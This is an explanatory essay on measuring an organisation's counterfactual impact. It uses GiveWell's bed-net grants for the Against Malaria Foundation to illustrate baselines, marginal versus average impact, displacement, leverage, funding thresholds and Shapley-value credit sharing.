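# Measuring an organisation's counterfactual impact: methods and their limits

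## What it means to measure an organisation's impact

An organisation's counterfactual impact is the value of what happened minus the value of what would have happened without the organisation. The concept applies to charities, aid agencies, companies and conservation projects, and the impact can be negative. People estimate it to decide where money should go, how to run a programme, or whether a public body's budget is justified. It is hard to estimate, mainly because nobody can observe what would have happened without the organisation. It is also hard because an organisation's effects can differ in kind, such as a child's survival and a family's income, and some take decades to appear.

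The Against Malaria Foundation (AMF), a British charity, buys insecticide-treated bed nets and works with national malaria programmes to get them to households. Its news page, *Coefficient Giving supports AMF with significant gift*, gives three running totals: $1,144,702,877 raised, 474,569,718 nets funded and 854,225,492 people protected. An auditor could check the money and the nets against the charity's accounts. The number of people protected is the number of nets multiplied by 1.8, to the last digit, so it adds no information to the net count and would not change if half the nets stayed in a warehouse.

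The charity evaluator GiveWell made a much fuller estimate for a recent grant. In May 2026 it approved $276 million for AMF to buy nets for the Democratic Republic of the Congo (DRC) and help distribute them between 2027 and 2029. According to GiveWell's *Against Malaria Foundation* (2026), the money will buy 92 million nets but increase the number that reach people by only about 46 million. This is mostly because the Global Fund, an international financier of malaria control, would otherwise have bought many nets itself. GiveWell expects the Global Fund to spend about $115 million on buying and delivering nets without the grant, and the same amount on delivery alone with it. The grant comes to $3 per net bought and $6 per additional net. GiveWell expects it to avert about 67,000 deaths, or one for roughly every $4,100.

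### Outputs, outcomes and welfare

Evaluators sort such figures by how far they are from the organisation's own work. OECD/IsDB's *Glossary of Key Terms in Evaluation and Results-Based Management for Sustainable Development* (2024) sets out the vocabulary that aid agencies share for this. Activities are the work that turns money and staff time into outputs; for AMF, they include ordering nets and hiring monitors. Outputs are the resulting goods and services, such as a delivered net. Outcomes are the short-term and medium-term effects of outputs, such as a child sleeping under the net and avoiding a bout of malaria. Welfare, meaning how well people's lives go, lies beyond these and is the reason for delivering nets.

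In the glossary, the plural "impacts" refers only to the ultimate or longer-term effects of an intervention. Counterfactual impact, by contrast, is the difference between what happened and what would have happened otherwise, and an evaluator can measure it at any point along the chain. The 46 million additional nets are a difference in outputs, and the 67,000 averted deaths are a difference further along. Readers can expect evaluations to use these terms inconsistently. Belcher and Palenberg (2018), in *Outcomes and Impacts of Development Interventions*, found many competing definitions of both "outcome" and "impact", some with fundamentally different meanings.

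Organisations understandably publish their outputs, because outputs are what their own staff control. But an organisation can deliver an output that does nobody any good. PlayPumps International installed 1,800 water pumps that doubled as merry-go-rounds, expecting children to pump water as they played. Giving What We Can's *What is counterfactual thinking and why should you care about it?* (2022) recounts that independent reviews then found that the pumps needed constant force, that village women often ended up pushing them, and that they gave about a fifth as much water per hour as the old hand pumps.

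Even the count of deliveries can be less reliable than it looks. The Against Malaria Foundation reports that monitors verified 99% of its last 215 million nets as reaching the intended households, while GiveWell assumes that 8% of nets in the DRC go astray before delivery. Both figures could be right, because they cover different sets of campaigns. Still, a donor should probably not assume that every net funded ends up over a bed.

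### The world without the organisation

Written as a formula, in nearly the form that Sempere (2019), in *Shapley values*, gives it, counterfactual impact is:

V(world with the organisation) − V(world without the organisation)

Here V is a single number for how well the whole world goes, so the formula includes side effects and effects on other organisations. For instance, GiveWell worries that the extra campaigns could overburden the DRC's national malaria programme and weaken its other work, and the formula would count any such harm. Timing also matters. The OECD/IsDB glossary calls a result "additional" if it would not otherwise have happened at all, or if it is larger, better, sooner, in a different place or for different people. GiveWell's *The Research behind Our $276 Million Grant for Malaria Nets in DRC* explains that part of the case for committing the money early is that previous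 campaigns there ran late because the government lacked the money to plan a full cycle.

Anyone using the formula still has to decide what to remove. Removing AMF's whole history is a much bigger change than removing one grant. The figure of 67,000 deaths is for the grant, so it measures marginal impact, the difference made by a larger or smaller budget. The description of the world without the organisation or the grant is called the baseline, and choosing it takes judgement.

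Nobody can observe that world. The statistician Paul Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, gave the standard account of why, using a model that Holland credits to Donald Rubin and that statisticians now call the potential-outcomes framework. It starts with a unit u, which may be a person or a plot of land; in the textbook chapter *Causality*, it may also be a firm. The unit could receive a treatment t or a control c, so it has two potential outcomes, Y(u, t) and Y(u, c). The effect of the treatment on that unit is the difference between them:

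Y(u, t) − Y(u, c)

A given child either gets a net this year or does not, so an evaluator sees only one of the two outcomes. Holland called this the "Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference". Better record-keeping cannot supply the other outcome, because it did not happen. The problem is easy to overlook when the answer seems obvious. Someone who flicks a light switch feels sure they have seen both outcomes, the dark room and the lit one, because they assume the room would have stayed dark if they had left the switch alone. They would be less sure if the light had been going on and off by itself all evening.

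Holland describes two ways around the problem. A scientist who knows a piece of equipment well can assume that it would behave today as it did yesterday, and use yesterday's reading as the missing value. A statistician can estimate the average effect across many units, rather than the effect on a single unit, by subtracting the mean outcome of untreated units from that of treated ones. Comparing thousands of children who have nets with thousands who don't can show how much nets reduce the death rate, although nobody can identify a particular child whom a net saved. Both approaches depend on assumptions that the evaluator cannot fully test, such as the assumption that the two groups of children would have fared alike without nets.

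The averaging works much better for nets than for the organisations that supply them, because there are millions of children but only one AMF, and the DRC will go through 2027 to 2029 only once. To work out what would happen without the grant, GiveWell had to reason from the Global Fund's rules, which cap any one country at 10% of its malaria money, and from conversations with the people involved. It concluded that about 16 of the country's 26 provinces would go without a mass campaign. That seems reasonable, but it is a forecast of how a few institutions would behave, and GiveWell lists the reaction of other funders among its main uncertainties. An estimate of an organisation's impact therefore often multiplies a well-tested quantity, such as what a net does for a child, by a much less certain one.

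### Three steps, with an example

A full measurement estimates the difference in outcomes, tracks it over time, and converts it into a common unit so that different kinds of outcomes can be compared on a single scale. Any of these steps can go wrong even if the others are done correctly. Suppose a small charity spends $150,000 on nets in a district with 10,000 children under five. All the figures for this district are invented but close to real ones.

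After the campaign, 8,000 of the children sleep under a net. With no campaign, 3,000 would have done so, using nets from clinics or shops. There was a 20% chance that another funder would have paid for the same campaign. Without the charity, the expected number of children under nets is therefore 0.2 × 8,000 + 0.8 × 3,000 = 4,000, so the charity's difference is the other 4,000, half of the 8,000 it can count. GiveWell's *Mass Distribution of Insecticide-Treated Nets (ITNs)* (2023) put the chance that another funder would step in at 20% to 60%, depending on the country and campaign. For Uganda, GiveWell cut its estimate by 32% to account for this chance, with a plausible range of 14% to 58%. Across that range, with everything else unchanged, the nets' cost-effectiveness falls from 20 times to 10 times that of giving people cash.

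Nets also wear out. Suppose the 4,000 extra children under nets in the first year fall to 2,500 in the second and 1,000 in the third, which makes 7,500 child-years of protection. If malaria kills 0.8% of unprotected children each year and a net halves that risk, the charity averts 0.4% × 7,500 = 30 deaths. An evaluator who measured the first year correctly and assumed the next two would match it would report 48, and one who stopped after the first year would report 16. In the DRC, GiveWell found that net use among infants in their first year of life fell from over 80% just after a campaign to about 50% two years later and about 20% after three years.

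Other effects appear only after the nets have gone. Children who escape malaria may earn more as adults. GiveWell estimated this effect from two studies of historical eradication campaigns and discounted their combined result by 70% because it doubted the quality of the evidence. Even so, income made up about 25% to 40% of the modelled benefits. For the invented district, suppose the later income is worth 1,500 years of doubled consumption, each of which is one person consuming twice as much for a year.

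The charity has now averted 30 deaths and produced 1,500 years of doubled consumption. Adding these together requires deciding how much each is worth relative to the other. GiveWell's 2023 model assigned a value of 1 to a year of doubled consumption and 116 to averting the death of a child under five. With those weights, the charity's total is 30 × 116 + 1,500 = 4,980 units. That is 0.033 units per dollar, about eleven times the benchmark of roughly 0.003 that GiveWell (2026) uses.

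A second programme might cost the same, save no lives and produce 4,000 years of doubled consumption. The nets score higher than this programme if a child's life has a weight of 116, but lower, at 3,240, if the weight is 58. The two evaluators therefore rank the programmes differently, although they agree on every fact about both. Setting the weights involves fine judgements. GiveWell, for example, currently assigns 84 units to saving a newborn and 134 to saving a five-year-old. As IDinsight's *Advancing the measurement of beneficiary preferences through updated methods* points out, anyone who divides a limited budget among programmes makes these trade-offs implicitly, even if they decline to set weights.

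### Ranking organisations and crediting them

Donors use such figures to choose between organisations. When GiveWell approved the DRC grant, its bar for funding was six times its benchmark. Its best guess for the grant was 16 times, with 25th and 75th percentiles of 5.4 and 20.8, so the 25th percentile was just below the bar. These estimates influence where a lot of money goes. According to GiveWell's *Announcing Our Largest Grant to Date*, its grants totalled more than $400 million in 2025, and it expects them to approach, and possibly exceed, $1 billion in 2026.

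Managers face the same kind of choice inside an organisation. In the Center for Global Development's *The Case for Counterfactual Thinking in Nonprofit Fundraising* (2025), the economist Seema Jayachandran compares a nonprofit that beats three qualified rivals to a $2 million government contract with one that persuades a rich donor to give $1 million that would otherwise have gone on a bigger yacht. Suppose the nonprofit does e times as much good per dollar as the next-best bidder. Measured in units of the good that bidder would do with $1 million, winning the contract adds 2(e − 1) and the donation adds e. The contract adds more only if e is greater than 2, which Jayachandran calls a high bar. Jayachandran concedes that a nonprofit could manipulate its estimate of what would have happened otherwise, which no outsider can check, and recommends using such estimates alongside revenue figures.

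The public, by contrast, wants to hold an agency to account. The OECD/IsDB glossary defines accountability for public managers as answering to taxpayers, civil society and communities for what they did, why and how, including the costs and any bad results. This partly involves assigning credit and blame, and counterfactual impact is a poor basis for doing so.

Ranking possible actions means estimating what would follow from each, whereas crediting organisations means dividing a result among the parties who brought it about. Holland similarly distinguishes the effects of causes, which statistics can measure, from the causes of effects. In the DRC, AMF buys the nets and the Global Fund pays for most of their delivery. If the campaign would fail without either one, each can truthfully claim all the lives saved, and their claims add up to twice the actual number. If either of two parties would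 have done the whole job alone, each has a counterfactual impact of zero, as Sempere observes of Newton and Leibniz and the invention of calculus. Dividing credit therefore needs a separate rule. A donor with one grant to make can usually do without such a rule, since only the effect of that grant is at stake, but a ministry that adds up the results of every agency it funds needs one to avoid counting some of the same children several times.

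## Choosing the world to compare with

"Without the organisation" can mean several things. The Against Malaria Foundation might never have existed. It might close today, leaving behind the nets it has already delivered. Or it might carry on without the last part of its budget. The same charity can look several times better or worse depending on which of these baselines an evaluator uses.

David Lewis's *Counterfactuals* (1973) gives the best-known account of what claims about such possible worlds, or complete ways things could have gone, mean. On this account, "if A had happened, C would have happened" is true when C happens in the worlds most like ours among those where A happens. So "if AMF had run out of money, fewer Congolese children would have nets" is about worlds that differ from ours in AMF's bank balance and as little else as possible. Worlds where malaria died out and AMF closed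 for lack of work are too unlike ours to affect whether the claim is true.

Lewis later added that the closest worlds usually share our history until shortly before the change, and then develop by the same laws of nature. An evaluator therefore has to decide what changes and when. If AMF never existed, the history of the DRC differs from ours by 2007, the year of AMF's earliest programme there according to GiveWell. Other charities and governments then have almost two decades to fill the gap. If AMF closes today, they have had no time to prepare. If AMF only loses its last tranche of funding, it can still decide which campaign to drop.

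Even a well-specified baseline can leave open what would have happened. If another funder's decision could easily have gone either way, some of the closest worlds contain its money and others don't. On Lewis's account, it is then false that the funder would have paid and also false that it would not have. Evaluators handle this by giving each possibility a probability and averaging the impact across them, weighted by those probabilities.

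The DRC grant shows how much the choice matters. GiveWell's estimate of 67,000 averted deaths compares a world with the grant to one without it. Isolating AMF's own contribution would require comparison with a world where AMF was absent but GiveWell still had the $276 million. GiveWell names the Global Fund and SANRU, the main organisation running net campaigns in the country, as potential alternatives for managing delivery, although it has no experience of making grants to either. If they could have bought and delivered the nets nearly as well, most of the 67,000 averted deaths are the effect of the money, and AMF's own contribution is only the deaths averted because it does the work better than they would have.

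### Average and marginal impact

Suppose a hypothetical charity spends $10 million and saves 2,000 lives a year. If it had never existed, other organisations would have grown up in its place and saved half of those people. If it closed today, other organisations would not be ready to replace it and would save only 400 of them in the coming year. The last $1 million of its budget pays for work in a low-risk district and saves 40 people whom nobody else would have reached.

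| Baseline | Additional lives | Spending | Cost per additional life | Decision it informs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It never existed | 1,000 | $10 million | $10,000 | Whether founding it was worthwhile |
| It closes today | 1,600 | $10 million | $6,250 | Whether to shut it this year |
| It loses its last $1 million | 40 | $1 million | $25,000 | Whether to give it a little more or less |

The $10,000 figure is an average over the whole organisation, and the $25,000 figure is marginal. A donor who can save a life elsewhere for $15,000 should give the next $1 million there, even though the charity's average is lower. A government that used the $25,000 figure to justify closing the charity would make the opposite mistake, because most of the budget does far more good per dollar than the last tenth. The $6,250 figure would rise towards $10,000 as other organisations built up capacity. A sudden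 closure, such as that of the US aid agency USAID in 2025, is therefore poor evidence about a world in which the agency never existed.

Marginal impact is usually below average impact because charities tend to do their best work first. But Founders Pledge, which advises entrepreneurs on their giving, points out in *How we think about charity evaluation* that extra money sometimes makes possible a better project than any before it. Extra money can also achieve nothing if a charity already has more than it can spend, which Founders Pledge thinks is more common than donors imagine, particularly among famous charities.

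The figures donors see are often averages. GiveWell (2021) puts the cost of saving a life through Malaria Consortium, a charity that gives children preventive malaria medicine, at $4,000, an average over grants made from 2022 to 2024. Two grants from March 2024 had estimates of about $3,500 in Borno, Nigeria, and $6,500 in Togo. GiveWell publishes the average because what the next dollar would fund keeps changing, and updating the figure each time would confuse people. An average seems fair for giving a rough idea of what donations achieve, but GiveWell assesses one programme in one place at a time when it makes its own grants.

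### When someone else would have acted

An organisation is replaceable to the extent that somebody else would have done its work. A doctor may save many lives, but as Probably Good's *Counterfactual Impact* notes, other doctors would have treated some of the same patients. Evaluators can easily underestimate how replaceable an organisation is. GiveWell reports in *Progress on Issues We Identified During Top Charities Red Teaming* that it had underestimated how many people would get nets without its campaigns, and that correcting this lowered its cost-effectiveness estimate by 20–25%.

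Besides replaceability, the calculation has to include what else the people or money no longer needed for the work can do. Displacement occurs when one funder's contribution leads another funder to spend its money elsewhere. GiveWell calls this "funging", from "fungibility".

The value of a dollar under displacement follows from two cases. Let v be the value per dollar of the programme, p the chance that others would have paid for it anyway, and b the value per dollar of what they fund instead. With probability 1 − p, nobody else would have paid, and the dollar adds v. With probability p, the programme would have gone ahead regardless, so the dollar adds only the b that the other funder now produces elsewhere. The expected value is:

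Value per dollar = (1 − p)v + pb

With p = 0.6, v = 10 and b = 6, the formula gives 4 + 3.6 = 7.6. An evaluator who ignored displacement would report 10, and one who treated displaced money as wasted would report 4. The formula can also be written as v − p(v − b), so displacement matters little if the other funder's next choice is almost as good. It assumes that the other funder would have covered the same costs at the same time, and that each dollar frees exactly one of theirs.

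GiveWell's *The fungibility question* (2024) estimates a 20% chance that one of the two largest malaria funders would step in to fund Malaria Consortium's programme in Sokoto, Nigeria, and a 65% chance in Togo. It values the Global Fund's alternative spending at about 14% of the programme's value. With these numbers and v set to 1, the formula implies that a dollar keeps 83% of its value in Sokoto and 44% in Togo. This difference accounts for much of the gap between GiveWell's overall estimates, which were about 30 times the value of cash transfers in Sokoto and 11 times in Togo.

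The weak point is p. When a reader asked why GiveWell had chosen 20% rather than 5% or 80%, a staff member replied that the probabilities are ["necessarily subjective guesses"](S1). GiveWell has sometimes checked what happened to programmes it declined to fund. Its *Revisiting leverage* (2018) cites an analysis of net distributions that AMF considered but did not fund, some of which other funders picked up. This is useful evidence, but the rejected distributions may differ from accepted ones in ways that also make them more or less appealing to other funders.

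The right value of p can also change quickly. In 2018 GiveWell thought there was a 60% chance that others would pay for AMF's marginal net distribution. GiveWell (2026) reports a much lower figure, 5%, for a $9.6 million grant recommended in August 2025 to deliver 4.4 million nets in the DRC's Ituri province. GiveWell had lowered this input for displacement from 15% after the United States cut foreign aid and the Global Fund in turn cut the DRC's malaria budget by 12%. At 5%, displacement reduced the grant's estimated cost-effectiveness by only 4%.

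In the $276 million grant, b is close to v, because the Global Fund spends the money the grant frees up on delivery in the same campaigns. The bigger risk may be to future rounds, which a formula for one grant does not capture. GiveWell provided 36% of the money for the DRC's previous round of net campaigns and expects to provide about two-thirds this time, and it worries that other funders could cut their commitments in later rounds.

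### Drawing other money in

GiveWell calls the opposite of displacement "leverage", where an organisation's spending causes others to spend more on a programme. In its example, a charity spends $5,000 on pills, which leads a government to spend $5,000 distributing them. Together they save 1,000 lives, but the government would otherwise have saved 250 lives with its money.

In 2011 GiveWell counted everyone's costs equally, which gives $10,000 ÷ 1,000, or $10 per life. From 2014 to 2016 it discounted the government's costs by half, because the government's alternative was half as effective, which gives $7.50. Since 2017 it has counted only the charity's own $5,000 and credited the charity with the 750 additional lives, which gives about $6.67.

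The current method matches the definition of counterfactual impact and is the right one for the charity's donors. But it relies heavily on a guess about what the government would have done without the charity. If the government would have saved 900 lives on its own, the charity's cost per additional life is $50, while the cost of the whole programme is still $10 per life. And if the government used the same method for its own spending, it and the charity would together claim more lives than they saved, a problem that the Shapley value addresses.

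These adjustments can be large. In 2018, the switch away from counting all costs equally doubled the estimate for the Schistosomiasis Control Initiative, a deworming charity, because governments and drug companies bore about 60% of its programmes' costs. The same change lowered the estimate for AMF by 20%. By contrast, GiveWell's leverage adjustment for the Ituri grant was only −1%.

### A community with one budget

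*Giving Multipliers* (Flynn-Do, 2022), a report for Founders Pledge, models displacement among donors who all want to do the most good. In this community model, the donors agree on the value of every funding opportunity and act as though they shared one budget. They fund the best opportunities first and work down the list until the money runs out. The "community bar", B, is the value per dollar of the best opportunity still unfunded.

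Suppose an outsider gives $1 million to a charity worth 2B per dollar, just as the community was about to give it the same amount. The community then moves its $1 million to the next opportunity, worth B per dollar, so the outsider's gift adds $1 million × B, half of what the outsider might expect. In the displacement formula, p is 1 and b is B.

Flynn-Do uses the model to evaluate organisations that raise money for effective charities. Suppose such an organisation raises M extra dollars for each dollar it spends, and the recipient charity is r times as good as the bar. A dollar spent on fundraising is worth MrB if r is below 1, and MB if r is 1 or more, however good the recipient is. A fundraiser with M = 3 is worth 3B if its recipients are twice as good as the bar, and 1.5B if they are half as good.

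Flynn-Do compares the actual world with one where the fundraiser never existed and no new organisation replaced it. The replacement is left out because the community would have had to pay for it too, and would probably have got a similar return. This makes sense for a community deciding how much to spend on fundraising, but it would mislead somebody deciding whether to start a fundraising organisation when another founder is about to start the same one. Donations that would have come in through an existing organisation do not count as additional, and groups such as Giving What We Can estimate the share of such donations by asking donors.

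Flynn-Do acknowledges the model's limits. Funders disagree about what is effective and don't all have access to the same opportunities, so they don't share a single threshold for funding. Some refuse to cover a charity's entire budget, so a gift from someone else can lead them to contribute. The model also assumes that money raised from outside the community would otherwise have done almost no good, which favours the fundraisers.

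Still, something like this does happen to small donors. GiveWell gives an example in which it has $15 million to allocate, and its top choice is a $5 million vitamin A programme run by Helen Keller Intl, followed by AMF. A donor who gives $50 to the vitamin programme frees $50 of GiveWell's money for AMF. The chance that others would have paid, p, is close to 1 for that donor but was about 5% for GiveWell's own grant in Ituri, so it depends on who is giving as well as on the programme.

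### Benefits that arrive all at once

Marginal estimates are easiest to make when a slightly larger budget does slightly more good. Côté and Steuwer (2022) argue in *Better vaguely right than precisely wrong in effective altruism* that charity evaluators assume this relationship holds, and that it often doesn't. They are criticising effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence to find the donations that do the most good. They accept that the assumption fits bed nets, but say it often doesn't fit efforts to change laws or social norms.

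They use the term "myopic marginalism" for the faulty method of working out what past donations achieved per dollar and assuming that the next dollar will do about as well. Their simplest counterexample is a farmer with a lump of hardened magma that takes two people to lift. One worker alone achieves nothing, so a farmer who predicted the second worker's output from the first's would never hire anyone, and the lump would stay in the field.

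Social norms can work the same way. Where men refuse to marry women who have not undergone genital mutilation, a family that abandons the practice alone puts its daughter at a disadvantage. In Côté and Steuwer's two-person version, each woman gets −1 if both conform and 4 if neither does, but a woman who refuses alone gets −3. In a larger community, refusing becomes the better choice once some number n of people refuse, and the practice collapses. Persuading the first n − 1 people does no good on balance and may harm them, while persuading the nth brings all the benefits. Footbinding in China lasted a thousand years and ended within a generation once a large enough minority had stopped.

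A threshold causes little trouble if its location is known. Côté and Steuwer give the example of a water treatment plant, which is useless until someone has paid its fixed costs. Net campaigns have thresholds too, since undelivered nets protect nobody. GiveWell had already funded the nets when it considered paying for delivery in Ituri. Unless the nets could have gone elsewhere, a strict comparison would have credited the delivery money with most of the campaign's benefit. GiveWell instead uses the full cost of buying and delivering a net, whichever part a grant covers. This avoids crediting the same protection to both grants.

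When nobody knows where the threshold is, a defender of marginal estimates can appeal to expected value, the average of the possible results weighted by their probabilities. Let x be the money already spent, d the next donation, T the unknown total needed and W the benefit of success. The expected benefit of the donation is:

W × P(x < T ≤ x + d)

Suppose success is worth 10,000 lives, and the funding threshold T is equally likely to be anywhere between zero and $100 million. The first $1 million has a 1% chance of reaching the threshold, so it is worth 100 lives in expectation, or one for every $10,000. If the campaign has spent $60 million without success, the threshold must lie between $60 million and $100 million. The next $1 million then has a 1 in 40 chance of reaching it and is worth 250 lives in expectation, or one for every $4,000. The expected value of the next donation has risen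 even though past donations have achieved nothing. It changes smoothly as spending grows, although the benefit itself comes all at once when the threshold is reached.

This is a good answer to the claim that lumpy benefits make marginal estimates impossible in principle. It also fits how some evaluators already work. When Founders Pledge assesses charities that campaign for policy change, it estimates a chance of success rather than extrapolating from past returns.

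The result depends almost entirely on the range assumed for T. If T could be anywhere up to $10 billion, the first $1 million is worth one life instead of 100. Founders Pledge notes that confusing a 1% chance of success with a 0.001% chance changes the expected value a thousandfold. History may not narrow the range much. Côté and Steuwer point out that footbinding existed only in China, and that the same practice may have different tipping points in different countries. The calculation also has to subtract any harm to people who refuse before the norm collapses.

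Some donors would respond by choosing programmes with better-known odds. Côté and Steuwer consider this preference reasonable but not rationally required. If every donor followed it, they argue, money would keep going to health and income rather than to liberty and justice. They conclude that donors may support either kind of charity. That seems right when the odds are very unclear, though they acknowledge that even a rough estimate can sometimes rule a campaign out.

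A small donation has no expected value if the campaign is known to fall short of its threshold even with that donation. Suppose success requires between $50 million and $60 million, and the campaign will otherwise raise only $20 million. Another $1 million has no chance of making a difference, but a foundation that added $40 million would be certain to succeed, at $4,000 per life. The marginal estimate is correct for the small donor, but the foundation would be wrong to rely on it, because it is deciding whether to give the whole $40 million.

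## Dividing credit when several organisations were needed

Suppose a donor gives $1 million to effective charities because an evaluator recommended them and a fundraising group passed the recommendation on. If both organisations were necessary, each has a counterfactual impact of $1 million, and the two figures add up to $2 million. If either would have persuaded the donor without the other, each has an impact of zero. Similarly, neither Newton nor Leibniz made a counterfactual difference to whether calculus was invented, because each invented it independently.

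### Why the figures don't add up

The figures are consistent because they come from different comparisons. The evaluator's impact is the difference between what happened and what would have happened if only the evaluator had been absent. The fundraiser's impact uses a scenario in which only the fundraiser is absent, and their joint impact uses one in which both are absent.

Let v(S) be the value that a group S would produce without the other participants, and let the value with nobody present be zero. For two organisations A and B, the sum of the separate impacts is:

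[v(AB) − v(B)] + [v(AB) − v(A)]

Let v(A) and v(B) be the good that organisations A and B would each do alone, and v(AB) the good they do together. Their counterfactual impacts add up to v(AB) only if v(AB) = v(A) + v(B), which means that each organisation does as much good alone as it adds to the other. The sum is too high when the organisations need each other and too low when they duplicate each other's work. The essay *Everyone's Making This Obvious Mistake All The Time* (2026) gives the example of a debate won by two judges' votes to one. The winning speaker and the two judges in the majority were each necessary, so all three are counterfactually responsible for a single victory.

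Adding such figures is called double counting, and it can badly mislead a funder. Suppose the evaluator and the fundraiser each spent $600,000 to bring about the $1 million gift. Each can truthfully report raising about $1.67 per dollar, yet together they spent $1.2 million to raise $1 million. If the evaluator will do its research regardless, a funder who pays for the fundraising raises $400,000 more than it spends, but a funder who has to pay for both raises $200,000 less than it spends. There is also a net loss of $200,000 if the evaluator would do the research only because the fundraiser had money to promote it, and would otherwise have given its $600,000 to the same charities. The funder needs to work out which other spending depends on its grant, and then calculate one counterfactual impact for the grant and that spending together.

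An outcome is overdetermined when it has more than one sufficient cause. In an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, two people shoot a third at the same moment, and either shot alone would have killed. In *Five mistakes in moral mathematics* (Parfit, 1984), Parfit argued that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together cause harm, even if the act itself makes no difference. He later took this back in a draft, *What We Together Do* (1988), which argues that we never need to appeal to the effects of what people do together. Whichever moral view is right, an evaluator can still remove both organisations at once and find a joint impact of $1 million, but this doesn't settle how much of it to credit to each. Dividing every claim by two doesn't help in general, because an organisation whose individual impact is zero would still get no credit.

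### The Shapley value

Anyone who pays organisations for results needs shares that add up to the whole result. If every participant is essential, each one's marginal contribution is the whole result, and *The Shapley Value*, a set of course slides by Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham, points out that nobody can pay each participant that amount. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a solution in the early 1950s. A participant's Shapley value is its average marginal contribution over all the orders in which the participants could have joined.

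Take a health ministry, A, that alone can authorise a vaccination campaign, and two charities, B and C, either of which could deliver it. The campaign is worth 120. Without the ministry there is no campaign, so the ministry's counterfactual impact is 120. Without B, C would do the work, and the reverse, so both charities have a counterfactual impact of zero. The three participants could have joined in six orders:

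| Order of joining | A adds | B adds | C adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0 | 120 | 0 |
| A, C, B | 0 | 0 | 120 |
| B, A, C | 120 | 0 | 0 |
| B, C, A | 120 | 0 | 0 |
| C, A, B | 120 | 0 | 0 |
| C, B, A | 120 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 80 | 20 | 20 |

In the first order, the ministry authorises a campaign that nobody can yet deliver, B makes delivery possible, and C adds nothing. B makes the difference in only one of the six orders, so its share is 120 ÷ 6 = 20.

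With many participants it is quicker to group the orders by who has already joined. For n participants, the Shapley value of participant i is:

φ(i) = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! ÷ n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

The sum is over every group S that excludes i, and |S| is the number of members in S. The first bracket is the fraction of joining orders in which exactly the members of S come before i. The second bracket is the amount i adds by joining S.

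Shapley derived this formula from conditions that a fair division should meet:

- Efficiency: the shares add up to the total value.
- Symmetry: participants who add the same amount to every group get the same share.
- Null player: a participant who never adds anything gets nothing.
- Linearity: if two projects are valued together, each participant's share is the sum of its shares in the two separately.

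Only one rule, the Shapley value, satisfies all of these axioms. The *Encyclopedia of Mathematics* entry "Shapley value" lists three axioms because it includes the null-player condition in its efficiency axiom.

With two participants, each one's Shapley value is what it could achieve alone plus half of the extra value from working together. In GiveWell's pill example, the charity and the government save 1,000 lives together, and the government would have saved 250 alone. If the pills are useless without distribution, the counterfactual impacts are 750 for the charity and 1,000 for the government. Working together saves an extra 750 lives, so the Shapley values are 375 for the charity and 625 for the government, which add up to 1,000.

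### The case for sharing credit

Sempere argues that people who each maximise their own counterfactual impact can do less good together than they could have. In one example, Alice and Bob have $1,000 each. Project P costs $2,000 and produces 15 units of value, while Q and R each cost $1,000 and produce 10. If both donors fund P, each has a counterfactual impact of 15. If one funds Q and the other R, each has an impact of only 10, but the total value is 20 units instead of 15. Each donor's Shapley value is 7.5 in the first case and 10 in the second, so it is higher under the better plan.

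The 2026 essay answers a similar puzzle by examining the counterfactuals more closely. If Bob would switch to R once Alice switched to Q, then Alice's switch raises the total from 15 to 20, and a proper estimate of its impact includes that increase. If Bob will fund P whatever happens, Alice should help complete it, because a half-funded P is worth nothing. This seems right, but if each expects the other to stick with P and they never talk, both will fund P, and neither can raise the total by switching alone.

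David Manheim (2023) complains in *Cooperative or Competitive Altruism, and Antisocial Counterfactuals* that effective altruists would rather see other people's money go to a shared goal, because that leaves more of their own for other things. GiveWell, for instance, assigns less value to its grants when the Global Fund would otherwise have paid. Two funders who both reason this way could each wait for the other to pay.

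A 2014 case analysed in Sempere's *Shapley Values II* (2020) shows how adjusting for another donor's gift can discourage honesty. A donor told GiveWell about a plan to give $1 million to the Schistosomiasis Control Initiative (SCI). GiveWell thought SCI should raise about $6 million in total, while the donor preferred $8 million. If GiveWell took the gift into account, it would recommend $1 million less from others, and SCI would still end up with $6 million. If the donor had kept quiet until the end of the giving season, SCI would have received $7 million. GiveWell split the difference. Sempere shows that Shapley values give the same result if the donor had no good alternative use for the money. A donor with a better alternative should get more than half of what they wanted.

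Rewards based on counterfactual impact are also open to abuse. Sempere discusses a case where X kills somebody and Y brings them back to life. Ozzie Gooen, a commenter, noticed that X's counterfactual impact is zero, because Y will undo the harm, while Y's is one life saved. The pair could repeat this a hundred times and collect a reward each time. If the life is worth 100, their Shapley values are −50 and +50, so rewards based on Shapley values would total zero for the pair.

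### Choosing actions by their share of the credit

Using shares of credit to decide what to do can lead to worse outcomes. In Parfit's Second Rescue Mission, four people can together save a hundred lives, and the mission fails if any of them is missing. One of them could instead go elsewhere and save fifty other people alone. If the four divide the credit equally, this person is credited with 25 lives for joining and 50 for leaving, so leaving looks better even though fifty fewer people would be saved in total.

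The Shapley value does better than equal division here because it takes the rescuer's outside option into account. The rescuer adds 50 when joining first, second or third, and 100 when joining last, for an average of 62.5. That is more than the 50 for leaving, so the rescuer joins. Directly comparing the 100 from joining with the 50 from leaving is a simpler way to reach the same answer.

The philosopher Toby Ord, whom Sempere quotes, raises a related problem for Alice and Bob. If Bob has already paid $1,000 towards P, Alice should complete it, even though her half of the credit, 7.5, is less than the 10 available from Q. Ord suggests treating settled decisions as part of the background and sharing credit only among people who are still deciding. Alice is then the only participant, so her Shapley value equals her counterfactual impact. Sempere worries that donors could exploit this by committing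 early to a favourite cause to draw in other people's money. That is a real risk between funders who deal with each other every year, but it matters much less for a one-off grant.

Shapley values can also reward redundant work. Manheim gives the example of three teams developing a vaccine, each with an independent 50% chance of success. Each team has a 12.5% chance of being the only one to succeed. These chances add up to 37.5%, well below the 87.5% chance that at least one team succeeds. Manheim fears that funders who rely on the 12.5% figure will sometimes support none of the teams. In the comments on the post, Toby Crisford replied that 12.5% is correct for a team that knows the other two will go ahead, but not if the others are still deciding.

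Crisford then supposed that a vaccine is worth 8 and each attempt costs 2. The expected net value is 2 with one attempt (0.5 × 8 − 2), 2 with two attempts (0.75 × 8 − 4) and 1 with three (0.875 × 8 − 6), so the third attempt reduces it by 1. But if all three teams go ahead, each gets credit for a third of the remaining 1, while a team that stays out gets none, so a team that wants credit will join. An evaluator could avoid this by also giving credit to a team that stays out, but this would reward it for a vaccine it never tried to make.

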